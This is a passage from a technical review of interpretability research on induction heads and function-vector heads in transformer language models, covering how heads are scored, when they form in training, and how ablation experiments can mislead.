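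Tests on random tokens also show what a head can do, which may be only part of what it normally does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described an experiment on two-layer attention-only models in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule that attends to exact matches and to the first token. The rule recovered about 65 per cent of the loss that the model incurred without the head. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10 per cent. Even in a very small model, about a quarter of the head's contribution came from attention that the standard description leaves out.

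The scores form a continuum, so researchers also have to choose a cutoff. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2 per cent of heads on each score, which is one head out of 48 in their smallest model and about 20 out of 1,024 in the largest. This makes models of different sizes easy to compare, but it selects heads even when none performs the function well. FV scores were very low in Pythia-70M and Llama 2, for instance, but the method still selected 2 per cent of the heads in each. A fixed score threshold can select no heads at all, but its value is arbitrary and has to change with the length of the test sequence.

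Whether the test includes the head's output matters even more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* requires a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both attention and copying. About 51 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass each threshold, and seven pass both, compared with the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated. The same rule selects 15 of 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B and 5 of 672 in Gemma-2-9B. Attention alone would have selected some of the opinion heads, since five of the top 20 in Mistral and three of the top 20 in Gemma pass the attention threshold, but none of them passes the copying threshold.

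Weighting the attention itself is a correction that takes less computation. Many heads put most of their attention on the start marker, where the value vector is often small and contributes little to the output. Feucht and colleagues therefore multiply each attention share by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescale the results to sum to one. If a head gives 60 per cent of its attention to a start marker whose value vector has length 0.1, 30 per cent to the right token and 10 per cent elsewhere, and the other value vectors have length 1, the right token's share rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.46 = 0.65. The weighted share still doesn't show whether the head promotes that token or suppresses it.

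One can also try to do without test prompts and read the weights. For copying, Olsson and colleagues take the eigenvalues λ_k of the matrix that describes how attending to each token changes every logit, and compute

Σ λ_k / Σ |λ_k|

which is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 when all are negative. For prefix matching, they combine the matching matrices W that link a head to each earlier head, giving more weight to earlier heads that attend to the previous token. They then add up the eigenvalues of the result. In small attention-only models, both measures agree well with the scores from random tokens.

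In larger models, MLP layers transform the vectors before a head reads them, so the product of the attention weights no longer describes what the head does. The second measure would also miss GPT-2's position-based induction heads, which do not get their information through the keys in this way. Researchers can still analyze a single head from its weights if they adapt the method by hand, as the next case shows.

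### Heads that attend to the right token and suppress it

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them as an unexplained curiosity. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues offered an explanation in *Copy Suppression* (2023), based on a detailed study of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. That model has only 12 layers, so such heads can evidently form in shallower models too.

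After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, because the word has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers checked both steps in the weights, after passing each token through the model's first MLP layer. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token put that token among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For 95.7 per cent, predicting a token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. The researchers then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions on web text remained.

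An attention head that suppresses copying can earn a high prefix-matching score even though its own attention does no prefix matching. One such head in GPT-2 Small attends to whichever token the earlier layers are predicting. On repeated random tokens, this is the same token an induction head would attend to, because induction heads in earlier layers predict the token that followed last time. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, this one most strongly suppressed both the repeated continuation on random tokens and a copied name in a test with ordinary sentences.

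The suppression head lowers GPT-2 Small's average loss, and removing its direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. A head can therefore work against copying and still improve predictions, so heads can't be divided simply into those that copy and those that do something unrelated.

### Heads with several jobs, and heads the test misses

A score from one kind of prompt doesn't measure a head's behaviour on other kinds. In Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found that head 2 in layer 11 had the third-highest score for copying single tokens, yet it also gave a good deal of attention to the ends of words, as concept heads do. They suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept. Similarly, Yin and Steinhardt consider whether FV heads that scored higher on induction earlier in training may still perform it, with a lower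 average score because their attention now also serves other purposes. They think it more likely that the heads' function really changed.

The standard test can also miss concept heads, which copy by meaning. It uses random tokens, which do not form words, so these heads have little to respond to. The concept heads of Feucht and colleagues had prefix-matching scores of at most about 0.20, well above chance but far below the scores of strong induction heads. Researchers who used only the standard score would probably leave out most of these heads and attribute any contribution they make to something other than copying.

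Feucht and colleagues designed a second attention score for these heads, which measures attention to the final token of the next word. They also computed causal scores by moving a head's output between prompts, so they could check how well attention predicts effect. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between the two scores was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying. Squaring these figures shows that attention accounts for about 40 and 19 per cent of the variation in causal scores. Attention is therefore a rather rough guide to which heads have the effect.

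### The overlap between induction heads and FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. In seven models, the top 2 per cent on the induction score and the top 2 per cent on the FV score had no heads in common. In the other five, between 5 and 15 per cent of the top induction heads were also top FV heads. Induction heads were mostly in early-middle layers, and FV heads were slightly deeper. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two types are mostly distinct.

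The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random sets of 20 heads from a model with 1,024 would have no head in common about two thirds of the time, and in the smaller models an overlap would be even rarer. An overlap of 5 to 15 per cent is more than the 2 per cent expected by chance. The figures do show, however, that the two scores don't pick out the same heads.

The two scores are also clearly correlated. The top FV heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the top induction heads were about as high on FV scores. If the scores were unrelated, both groups would be near the 50th percentile. These percentiles may partly exaggerate the relationship, since most heads score low on both, and a head can reach the 90th percentile without a high absolute score. Heads of both types are also concentrated around the middle of the network, so anything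 else that distinguishes middle layers would raise both scores together.

Whatever its cause, the correlation confounds any simple comparison of the two types. In a model with 1,024 heads, the 90th to 95th percentile corresponds to ranks of roughly 50 to 100. Ablating the top 100 heads by induction score will therefore also remove many of the strongest FV heads, and if few-shot accuracy falls, either type could be responsible. Ablating only a few heads reduces the problem but may leave enough similar heads to perform the task. To separate the two types, Yin and Steinhardt introduced ablation with exclusion, which sets aside the top heads of the other type before removing any.

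Another way to separate correlated types is to look at what their outputs do. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the top concept head was also the top FV head, by a large margin. Yet the two groups had different effects on translation, which the scores alone would not have revealed. Moving FV-head outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made Llama-2-7b translate the German word into English instead of Russian. Moving concept-head outputs changed the word but not the language.

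### From a list of heads to a share

Researchers can use these scores to choose candidate heads for an experiment and to compare models or stages of training, as Şahin and colleagues did when they found fewer and weaker induction heads after altering the training loss. But no score gives a head's share of the token-loss difference, measured in nats on ordinary text. That share depends on how often patterns repeat in the text, how strongly the head's output affects the prediction, and whether other heads would have made the same contribution. Two heads with prefix-matching scores of 0.9 could therefore have very different shares. Causal scores for single heads don't give the share either. The highest concept-copying score in Llama-2-7b was only 0.0011, which means the head raised the probability of the target token by about a tenth of a percentage point. Yet ablating the top concept heads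 together seriously impaired translation, so researchers can't simply add up the scores of single heads.

A possible way around this is to compare whole models and test whether those with stronger induction heads gain more from context. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) correlated the highest induction score in each of eight small open models with the model's gain from context. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.57 (p = 0.139). With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the data are compatible with anything from a slightly negative relationship to a very strong positive one. Saldaña Ulloa calls the trend suggestive and notes that models from the same family are not independent.

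Testing more models would be of limited help. All eight had a head that scored between 0.869 and 0.978, against a chance level of about 0.011, so the comparison included no model without strong induction heads. The study also measured the gain on a synthetic copying task, and induction heads copy by definition, so even a perfect correlation would be little evidence about ordinary text. The token-loss difference would be hard to use instead, because it was always close to 0.4 nats in the 2022 models with more than one layer, which leaves almost no variation for a score to explain.

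## The sudden change early in training and what the coincidence proves

At the start of training, a model has no strong induction heads and gains little from context, so researchers can compare the same model before and after the heads form. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that the heads and most of the gain from context appear at about the same time.

### What changes in the window

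The team trained its small models of one to six layers for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens and saved a snapshot every 50 steps. The larger models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters came from an existing series with far fewer snapshots. For each snapshot, the team computed every head's prefix-matching score and the model's token-loss difference.

Roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, some heads quickly acquire high prefix-matching scores. (In the paper's notes on the small models, the change occurs at 1 to 3 billion tokens.) In the same window, the token-loss difference rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stays there. The average loss, which otherwise falls more and more slowly, briefly falls faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Ordinary one-layer models show none of these changes.

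The bump and the rise in the token-loss difference are largely the same event measured in two ways, so they are not entirely separate evidence. Most of an 8,192-token context comes after the 500th token, so if predictions there improve by a quarter of a nat, the average loss must fall by nearly as much unless early predictions get worse.

Olsson and colleagues compared losses on the opening of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window to see which predictions changed. Most of the changes were at repeated tokens. The model became much better at predicting "leys" in a later occurrence of "The Dursleys", but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where it now predicted "Dursley" again. A mechanism that repeats earlier continuations would cause this error, but a general improvement in the use of context probably would not. They present the passage only as an illustration.

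"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also recorded each model's losses on the same 10,000 tokens throughout training and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The paths of all models with more than one layer turned sharply during the sudden change early in training. The turn shows that the change affects predictions broadly, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### From timing to cause

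Two abrupt changes are very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models, so the induction heads and the gain in in-context learning are almost certainly connected. The simplest explanation is that the heads produce the gain. Olsson and colleagues write that, since over 75 per cent of the final gain arises in the window, one might "naively" attribute that share to the induction heads.

The 75 per cent figure is uncertain even as a measure of what happens in the window. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats is only 62 per cent of the final value, and the share reaches 75 per cent only if the difference starts at 0.1 nats or less. More importantly, the calculation includes everything that improves while induction heads form, whether or not they cause the improvement.

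The large models have hardly any measurements in the window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Their snapshots came at doubling intervals, with one at 2,048 steps, or 2.15 billion tokens. If the number of tokens per step was constant, the next two came at 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls in the window. Each large model had about 15 snapshots in all, whereas a small model had about 40 within a window of 2 billion tokens. Two changes in a large model could therefore be a billion tokens apart and still appear simultaneous.

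Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, shows how easily this can happen. Xu examined ten training snapshots of each of three open models, all with about a billion active parameters, and counted the heads that showed each of several attention patterns. The table gives the number of training tokens, in billions, at the first snapshot that met each criterion.

| Criterion | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
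|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 30 heads attending to the previous token | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| At least 30 heads attending to the current token | 6 | 52 | 20 |
| At least 10% of heads attending mainly to the start marker | 6 | 264 | 41 |

In Pythia, all four changes seem to happen together, but the preceding snapshot is at 1 billion tokens, so their order is unknown. The first public OLMoE snapshot is already at 20 billion tokens. In OLMo, the same four changes are spread over more than 200 billion tokens. Someone with only the Pythia snapshots might well conclude that a single event caused all four.

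The agreement between the 34 models is also weaker evidence than 34 independent results would be, because the team trained each model only once and all models with the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. A second set of small models, which learned only from books, went through a similar change, so the change does not depend on one dataset. The schedule of training settings doesn't seem to explain it. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, changed only at about 5 billion tokens. However, the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window in the small models.

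More frequent snapshots would not rule out a shared cause, such as learning to combine heads across layers, which could produce induction heads and other useful combinations at the same time. Barez and colleagues add that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the head is necessary at that point in training, not that its formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues also tried a more direct test, which was to change the architecture so that induction heads can form earlier.

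### Where the jump occurs

If other combinations of heads contributed much to the jump, the jump should also appear where copying can't supply the answer. Şahin and colleagues checked this in an ordinary model with a billion parameters, saving a snapshot every 100 steps. The token-loss difference jumped as usual when measured on all texts, but the jump disappeared when they kept only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied.

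This is better evidence that exact copying drives the jump than the original coincidence was, because it separates two explanations that predict the same overall curve. It doesn't exclude every alternative, though. Newly formed induction heads also make wrong predictions at non-copyable positions, as with "Mrs Potter", and if these became more common just as another mechanism began to help, the two effects could partly cancel. The result also covers only the sudden part of the gain, not how large the gradual part becomes later.

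Timing can mislead when the measure is few-shot accuracy. Şahin and colleagues found that a model whose training discouraged copying had no phase change, yet its ability to answer abstractive tasks began at about the same point as in a normally trained model. Evidently, this ability can begin when induction heads form without depending on the sudden change in them.

### What determines when induction heads form

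Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the amount of text that a model sees before each update of its weights. From their own small models and six Pythia models, they derived a formula for the number of training tokens N at which prefix-matching scores start to rise:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Here B is the batch size (the number of sequences per update) and C is the length of each sequence. When the batch size doubles, the heads form after 23 per cent fewer updates but 55 per cent more tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, which overstates the accuracy somewhat because the number of tokens is itself the number of updates multiplied by B and C. When the researchers predicted the number of updates for models they had left out of the fit, their predictions usually explained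 80 to 90 per cent of the variation.

Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed in models of 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with the same batch size and context length should therefore form them at about the same time, whatever their size. This matters for the 2022 argument because similar timing in small and large models is then not evidence that the heads are equally important in both.

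For Pythia's settings, the formula predicts that the rise starts at about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. The 2022 models used sequences of 8,192 tokens and, judging from their token counts, batches of about 128. For those settings, the formula predicts a start at about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the change that Olsson and colleagues observed. Those models' sequences were four times longer than any used to fit the formula, and their learning rate rose slowly. Either could explain the discrepancy.

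Whether induction heads form depends on how much the training text repeats itself. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, prefix-matching scores rose more steeply but did not clearly start rising earlier or later. No induction heads formed at a share of 30 per cent. The team then trained 60 models on artificial text, separately varying how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it again. Reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed when 10 per cent of tokens were reappearances and the same token followed as before 90 per cent of the time. They did not form when the two percentages were swapped, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs.

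Induction heads form when copying reliably predicts the next token. This supports the modest claim that they contribute to the sudden improvement in in-context learning, since they would be unlikely to form if they didn't lower the loss. But repetition in the training text could cause both the heads and the improvement, because any other mechanism that exploits repetition would learn from the same passages, perhaps at the same time.

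Models trained on natural text formed no induction heads when the context was 16 tokens or fewer. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum reported that four tokens were enough on artificial data. The minimum length evidently depends on how useful copying is in the data.

### Why the change is sudden

A sudden change in a model does not require a sudden change in its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples most influence induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores rose sharply. Inserting influential samples into the critical 100 steps worked better than inserting random ones, whether the influential samples came from earlier or later in training. The heads continued to develop even when the experimenters masked 95 per cent of the samples in those steps. The study proposes that training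 builds up the necessary changes steadily until they reach a threshold.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, show how this can work in a very small model. Its context contains N items, each followed by a label, and ends by repeating one item, whose label the model must give. In a simplified two-layer transformer, three numbers describe almost everything the model learns. They measure how strongly the first layer attends from each label to the item before it, how strongly the second layer matches the repeated item, and how strongly the output copies what the second layer retrieves.

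Training increases these numbers in reverse order:

1. The output learns to copy first. Before attention has learned anything, the second layer returns an average over the context, which is still slightly useful because it includes the right label.
2. The second layer then learns to match. The untrained first layer already mixes a faint trace of each item into the position of its label, and this gives the second layer something to work with.
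3. Once the other two parts work, the first layer has a strong incentive to attend to the right place, and it learns to do so quickly.

Each part is of little use until the others are at least partly in place, which is why performance improves suddenly after a long period of slow progress. The total learning time grows with the square of N, the number of pairs, so doubling N makes learning take four times as long. This seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues' finding that longer contexts produced induction heads after fewer updates. They explain a similar conflict with another study by pointing out that a longer context supplies more tokens per update and, in natural text, more repeated pairs, but also makes the right position harder to find. The calculation by Muşat and colleagues isolates the last effect, because it assumes training on the whole data distribution at every step and exactly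 one useful match per context.

When Muşat and colleagues trained only the three numbers that make up an induction head, the loss fell in much the same way as in the full model. In this setting, the formation of the head explains the whole improvement. The result shows why induction heads form abruptly, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain on ordinary text they provide, because the task can only be solved by copying.

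### One curve, several circuits

When copying isn't enough, even a tiny model may go through several changes. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained a two-layer model on three tasks, each of which assigned different labels to the same items. Every prompt gave four labelled examples from one task and then a new item. The model had to work out which task the examples came from and recall the new item's label in that task. Accuracy rose in three jumps, each with its own attention pattern:

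| Phase | What the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the new item | 30–40% |
| 2 | The new item and the labels in the examples | About 75% |
| 3 | Each example's item and label together | 100% |

The second phase relies on a shortcut. Suppose there are only two tasks, the new item is labeled "red" in one and "blue" in the other, and no label occurs twice within a task. If "red" already appears as the label of another item, the answer must be "blue". The model can therefore rule out a task without checking which label belongs to which item.

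In the third phase, the first layer combines each label with the item before it, much as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit. The same first step can therefore support both copying and computing an answer that does not appear in the prompt. This gives some support to the concern about a shared cause, since a model that learns to combine neighbouring tokens has learned a step that both abilities use.

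Minegishi and colleagues also trained models with several heads per layer. Different heads specialised in different circuits, and the accuracy curve became smoother, although the circuits still changed abruptly. Several sudden changes can therefore produce a smooth curve. The token-loss difference averages over far more varied predictions than accuracy on this toy task does, so its long plateau after the phase change is weak evidence that nothing important happens during that period.

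In the models that Xu examined, the set of induction heads changed during the plateau. The sets at formation and at the end of training shared only about a third of their combined members. In OLMo, the difference came entirely from new heads joining. In the other two models, strong early heads also lost the induction pattern. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE at first gave the correct position 165 and 156 times as much attention as a uniform baseline, but by the end these ratios had fallen to about 3 and 1. A head in Pythia that did not qualify as an induction head at formation later reached 113 times the baseline. Each set contains only a handful of heads, so one or two changes greatly affect the overlap. The study also tested only exact copying, which survived the turnover. It shows that different heads can take over the same function, but not that a different kind of mechanism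 became responsible for part of the token-loss difference.

### Function-vector heads arrive later

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and FV heads through eight snapshots of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens). FV heads appeared near step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens), and their scores kept rising until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve around when induction heads formed and kept improving throughout training.

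FV heads can't explain the start of this improvement if they appear only at step 16,000. Induction heads may cause the start, either directly or because the answers to some few-shot questions appear among the examples. But induction scores level off or decline slightly after their initial rise, so induction heads don't explain the continued improvement. The gradual strengthening of FV heads fits it better. Two mechanisms could therefore contribute at different times to what looks like one ability. Eight snapshots are enough to establish the order of these changes but too few to time them exactly.

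Many FV heads began as strong induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse, since heads that finished as induction heads had low FV scores throughout. This asymmetry is suggestive, but FV heads appeared later, so a change in the other direction had less time to occur.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the FV mechanism, which would explain both the order and the direction of the change. The FV heads that never had high induction scores are evidence against the conjecture, although they might still depend on induction heads elsewhere in the model. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still develop.

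Alternatively, these heads may still perform induction alongside other functions. Yin and Steinhardt object that if few-shot accuracy depended on this combination, FV heads with low induction scores should be less important, but removing those heads substantially reduces accuracy.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the alternative explanation predicts that a head can have a low induction score and still contribute to induction. Similarly, Xu found that some heads that lost their induction pattern came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still damaged the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Other former induction heads came to attend mainly to the start marker and no longer mattered for this ability. A head's score can therefore fall either because its function has really changed or because it has taken on a new role in the same circuit,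 and only removing the head can show which.

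## Removing heads from trained models

The most direct way to test whether a trained model relies on its induction heads is to run it without them. In an ablation, the experimenter leaves the weights unchanged but replaces the output of chosen heads with something uninformative while the model runs, then measures how much worse the predictions become. Different choices of heads, replacement output and measure can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

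### Choosing a replacement

Replacing a head's output vector o with another vector r changes the residual stream by r − o. The simplest choice is r = 0. But part of a head's output may be nearly the same on every input, and later layers adapt to that part during training. If a head writes 5.0 on average in some direction and 5.4 at the position of interest, setting its output to zero removes 5.4, of which only 0.4 is specific to this text. Later layers then receive activations unlike those in training, and predictions may get worse for that reason alone.

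Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some dataset, which in this example removes only the 0.4. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, averaged over 500 long samples of English sentences, while Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their few-shot task data. An average over few-shot prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a short answer comes next, so substituting it removes less.

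One can also replace the head's output with its output on a different text. This keeps the activation realistic but brings in information about the other text. An induction head's output would then promote a token from that text, so the ablation would add an error as well as remove the head's contribution.

Researchers can also record all attention patterns on a normal run, then run the model again with those patterns fixed and one head's output removed. In a model without MLPs, the resulting change in the logits is close to what the head contributed, and Olsson and colleagues consider this a principled way to measure contributions in such models. However, the method misses a head's effect on where later heads attend. If one removes a previous-token head while the patterns stay fixed, the induction head still attends to the right place, so the previous-token head looks unimportant even though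 the induction head could not have found that place without it.

The same name can also refer to different operations. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses "mean ablation" for giving a head equal attention scores at all positions. The head can no longer match anything, but it still outputs an average of what is in the text, which could give later layers information about the text's topic.

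### Choosing heads, controls and a measure

Removing any ten heads is likely to do a model some harm, so an ablation needs a control with the same number of randomly chosen heads removed. Ideally, the random heads come from the same layers as the induction heads, because a head's importance may depend on where it is in the network. Crosbie and Shutova matched layers this way, so if they removed three induction heads from layer 24, they removed three random heads from that layer in the control.

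Because induction and FV scores are correlated, Yin and Steinhardt also used ablation with exclusion. They spared the top 2 per cent of FV heads when they removed induction heads, and spared the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed FV heads. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't fully separate the two types. In a model with 1,024 heads, it spares about 20 FV heads, so removing 20 per cent of all heads, or about 200, may still remove many FV heads that rank just below those. Exclusion also spares any head near the top of both rankings, whichever type is being removed, so neither result includes that head's contribution. If some heads do both jobs, the method underestimates the effect of both mechanisms.

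Then there is the choice of what to measure. For few-shot accuracy, it is simply the drop in correct answers. For loss, let δ_i be the rise in average loss at position i that the ablation causes. The token-loss difference then changes by

Δ_ablated − Δ_intact = δ_50 − δ_500

so it falls only if the ablation hurts prediction more at token 500 than at token 50.

### Why the damage can mislead

Suppose two heads each raise the logit of the right token by 6, and without them a wrong token leads by 2. If these two tokens are the only candidates, the results are as follows:

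| Heads present | Lead of the right token, in logits | Its probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| Either one | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Removing either head leaves the answer right and hardly changes the loss, but removing both makes the answer wrong. An experimenter who tested each head separately and added up the effects would estimate their combined effect on the loss at about 0.04 nats instead of 2.13. The same method overestimates the effect of heads that depend on each other. If copying needs both a previous-token head and an induction head, removing either one destroys it, so adding the two effects counts the behaviour twice.

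Layer normalisation can similarly hide part of a head's contribution. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final vector to a standard length. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction that favours the right token, and the rest of the vector has length 4 at right angles to that direction. The total length is √(6² + 4²) = 7.2, so after rescaling to length 1 the useful part is 6/7.2 = 0.83. Without one of the heads, the total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the useful part is 3/5 = 0.60. Removing half of the heads' contribution therefore reduces the useful part by only 28 per cent.

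Later layers can also compensate for a missing head, which is known as self-repair. The suppression head that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small suggests how this can happen, because it lowers the logit of whichever token the earlier layers predict. If an induction head adds 3 to a token's logit and a suppression head removes a third of that, the net gain is 2. Without the induction head there is nothing to suppress, so the ablation shows an effect of 2 although the head contributed 3. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) cites several studies of such compensation, some of which occurs through changes in suppression.

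MLP layers complicate the results further because they respond nonlinearly to the heads' output. Olsson and colleagues give two examples. Removing a head may shift the input to some MLP neurons so far from normal that they stop working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role. Alternatively, an MLP layer may draw on two heads but function reasonably well with one, so removing either head has little effect.

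### Heads that work against each other

A group of heads can also seem unimportant because its members' effects cancel out. Wang tested this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is greater than 7", and then a new pair for the model to label. Wang looked for heads whose direct effect on the answer depended on the labels in the examples, then tested each one on pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it.

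Wang then removed each group by setting its outputs to zero and, on 500 new prompts, measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. For one family of rules in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the eight writers lowered this difference by 0.25 nats, and removing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing all 14 heads changed it by 0.00, so testing only the whole group would have made these heads appear to do nothing.

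The exact cancellation occurred only in that case. In the other five combinations of model and rule family, removing both groups lowered the measure by 0.13 to 0.78 nats. Even in the first case, mean ablation of both groups lowered it by 0.17 nats.

The replacement value mattered even more for accuracy. On a second family of rules, the 1-billion-parameter model was right 54.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 31.2 per cent when Wang replaced the writers' output with zeros but rose to 63.4 per cent when Wang used averages, so the same heads can appear essential or harmful depending on the replacement.

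Accuracy and log-probability can also move in opposite directions within a single ablation. On these rules, zeroing both groups in the smallest model lowered the average preference for the correct label by 0.14 nats, yet accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen when small shifts correct some wrong answers while larger shifts on other prompts lower the average without changing the answers.

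With all heads in place, these models did little better than chance, choosing correctly between two labels only 55 to 61 per cent of the time. Wang also didn't select heads by the usual FV score, so the groups may not match the FV heads in other studies. Whether a head cancels can also depend on the task. One group of cancellers supported correct answers on antonym prompts, where removing the group lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56.

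Something similar could affect ablations of induction heads. Heads that suppress copying can have high prefix-matching scores, and the studies of larger models described below all rank induction heads by attention alone. Their ablations may therefore remove some heads that suppress copying along with heads that copy, which would make copying look less important than it is.

### Single heads in small models

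Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on models with one to six layers. They removed one head at a time, at many points in training, and measured the loss on 10,000 examples each time. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models. This partly addresses the worry that the mechanism might change while the token-loss difference stays at 0.4 nats, since it evidently did not change in these small models.

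Removing most of the other heads *increased* the token-loss difference. Suppose the model's loss on a name is 2 nats at token 50 and 1 nat at token 500, where it can copy the name from earlier in the text. Removing a head that supplies general knowledge about names might raise the losses to 2.5 and 1.1. The model then predicts worse at both positions, but the difference grows from 1.0 to 1.4 because copying makes up for most of the damage at token 500. A rise in the token-loss difference after removing a head therefore doesn't mean that the head was impairing in-context learning.

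The team did not repeat this test on its large models. Larger models have more heads and each run takes more compute, so the compute needed to test every head grows roughly as the 1.33 power of the number of parameters. A model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much. Removing the highest-scoring heads as a group, as later researchers did, takes far less compute and reduces the problem of redundancy, but it does not show what each head contributes.

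### Pattern recognition in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova used mean ablation to remove the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from two larger models. One per cent is about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 in InternLM2-20B. In some tasks, the models had to label a short string "Foo" if it followed a pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if it did not. In other tasks, the labels depended on the categories of two words, so "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) got a different label from "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). In tasks with only two labels, no example in the prompt shared a word with the question in the same role, so the model could not answer by finding an identical word. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the tasks.

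| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama: word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama: word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2: repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
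| InternLM2: word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2: word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The largest drop from removing 1 per cent of heads was about 32 percentage points, on repeated letters. In InternLM2, the largest was 18 points. When 3 per cent were removed, the largest drops were 40 and 36 points. Removing random heads from the same layers did much less harm, so these particular heads are clearly important for the tasks.

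It is less clear that induction heads matter *because* they perform induction. To test this, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked each token's attention to any token that had followed a similar one. In Llama, blocking 1 per cent of heads this way reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3 per cent, nearly as low as removing them did. But in these prompts a label always follows a colon, so the block kept the final colon from attending to any of the example labels. FV heads also attend mainly to the example labels, so the block would disable them too.

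In InternLM2, blocking 3 per cent of heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 61.2 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent when the heads were removed. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on the induction pattern. Blocking might equally do more damage because a blocked head attends elsewhere and produces misleading output, whereas replacing its output with an average is fairly harmless.

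On ordinary language tasks, the study measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On a task of judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1 per cent of induction heads from Llama reduced this benefit by 64 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it by 12 per cent. Like the token-loss difference, the benefit is a gap between two results, so a change in either one can change it. On one task in InternLM2, removing random heads seemed to reduce the benefit more than removing induction heads did, partly because accuracy without examples had risen.

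Crosbie and Shutova didn't protect the FV heads from ablation in any of these tests. They also acknowledge that an ablation cannot show that the heads it targets are the only mechanism involved.

### Sparing the function-vector heads

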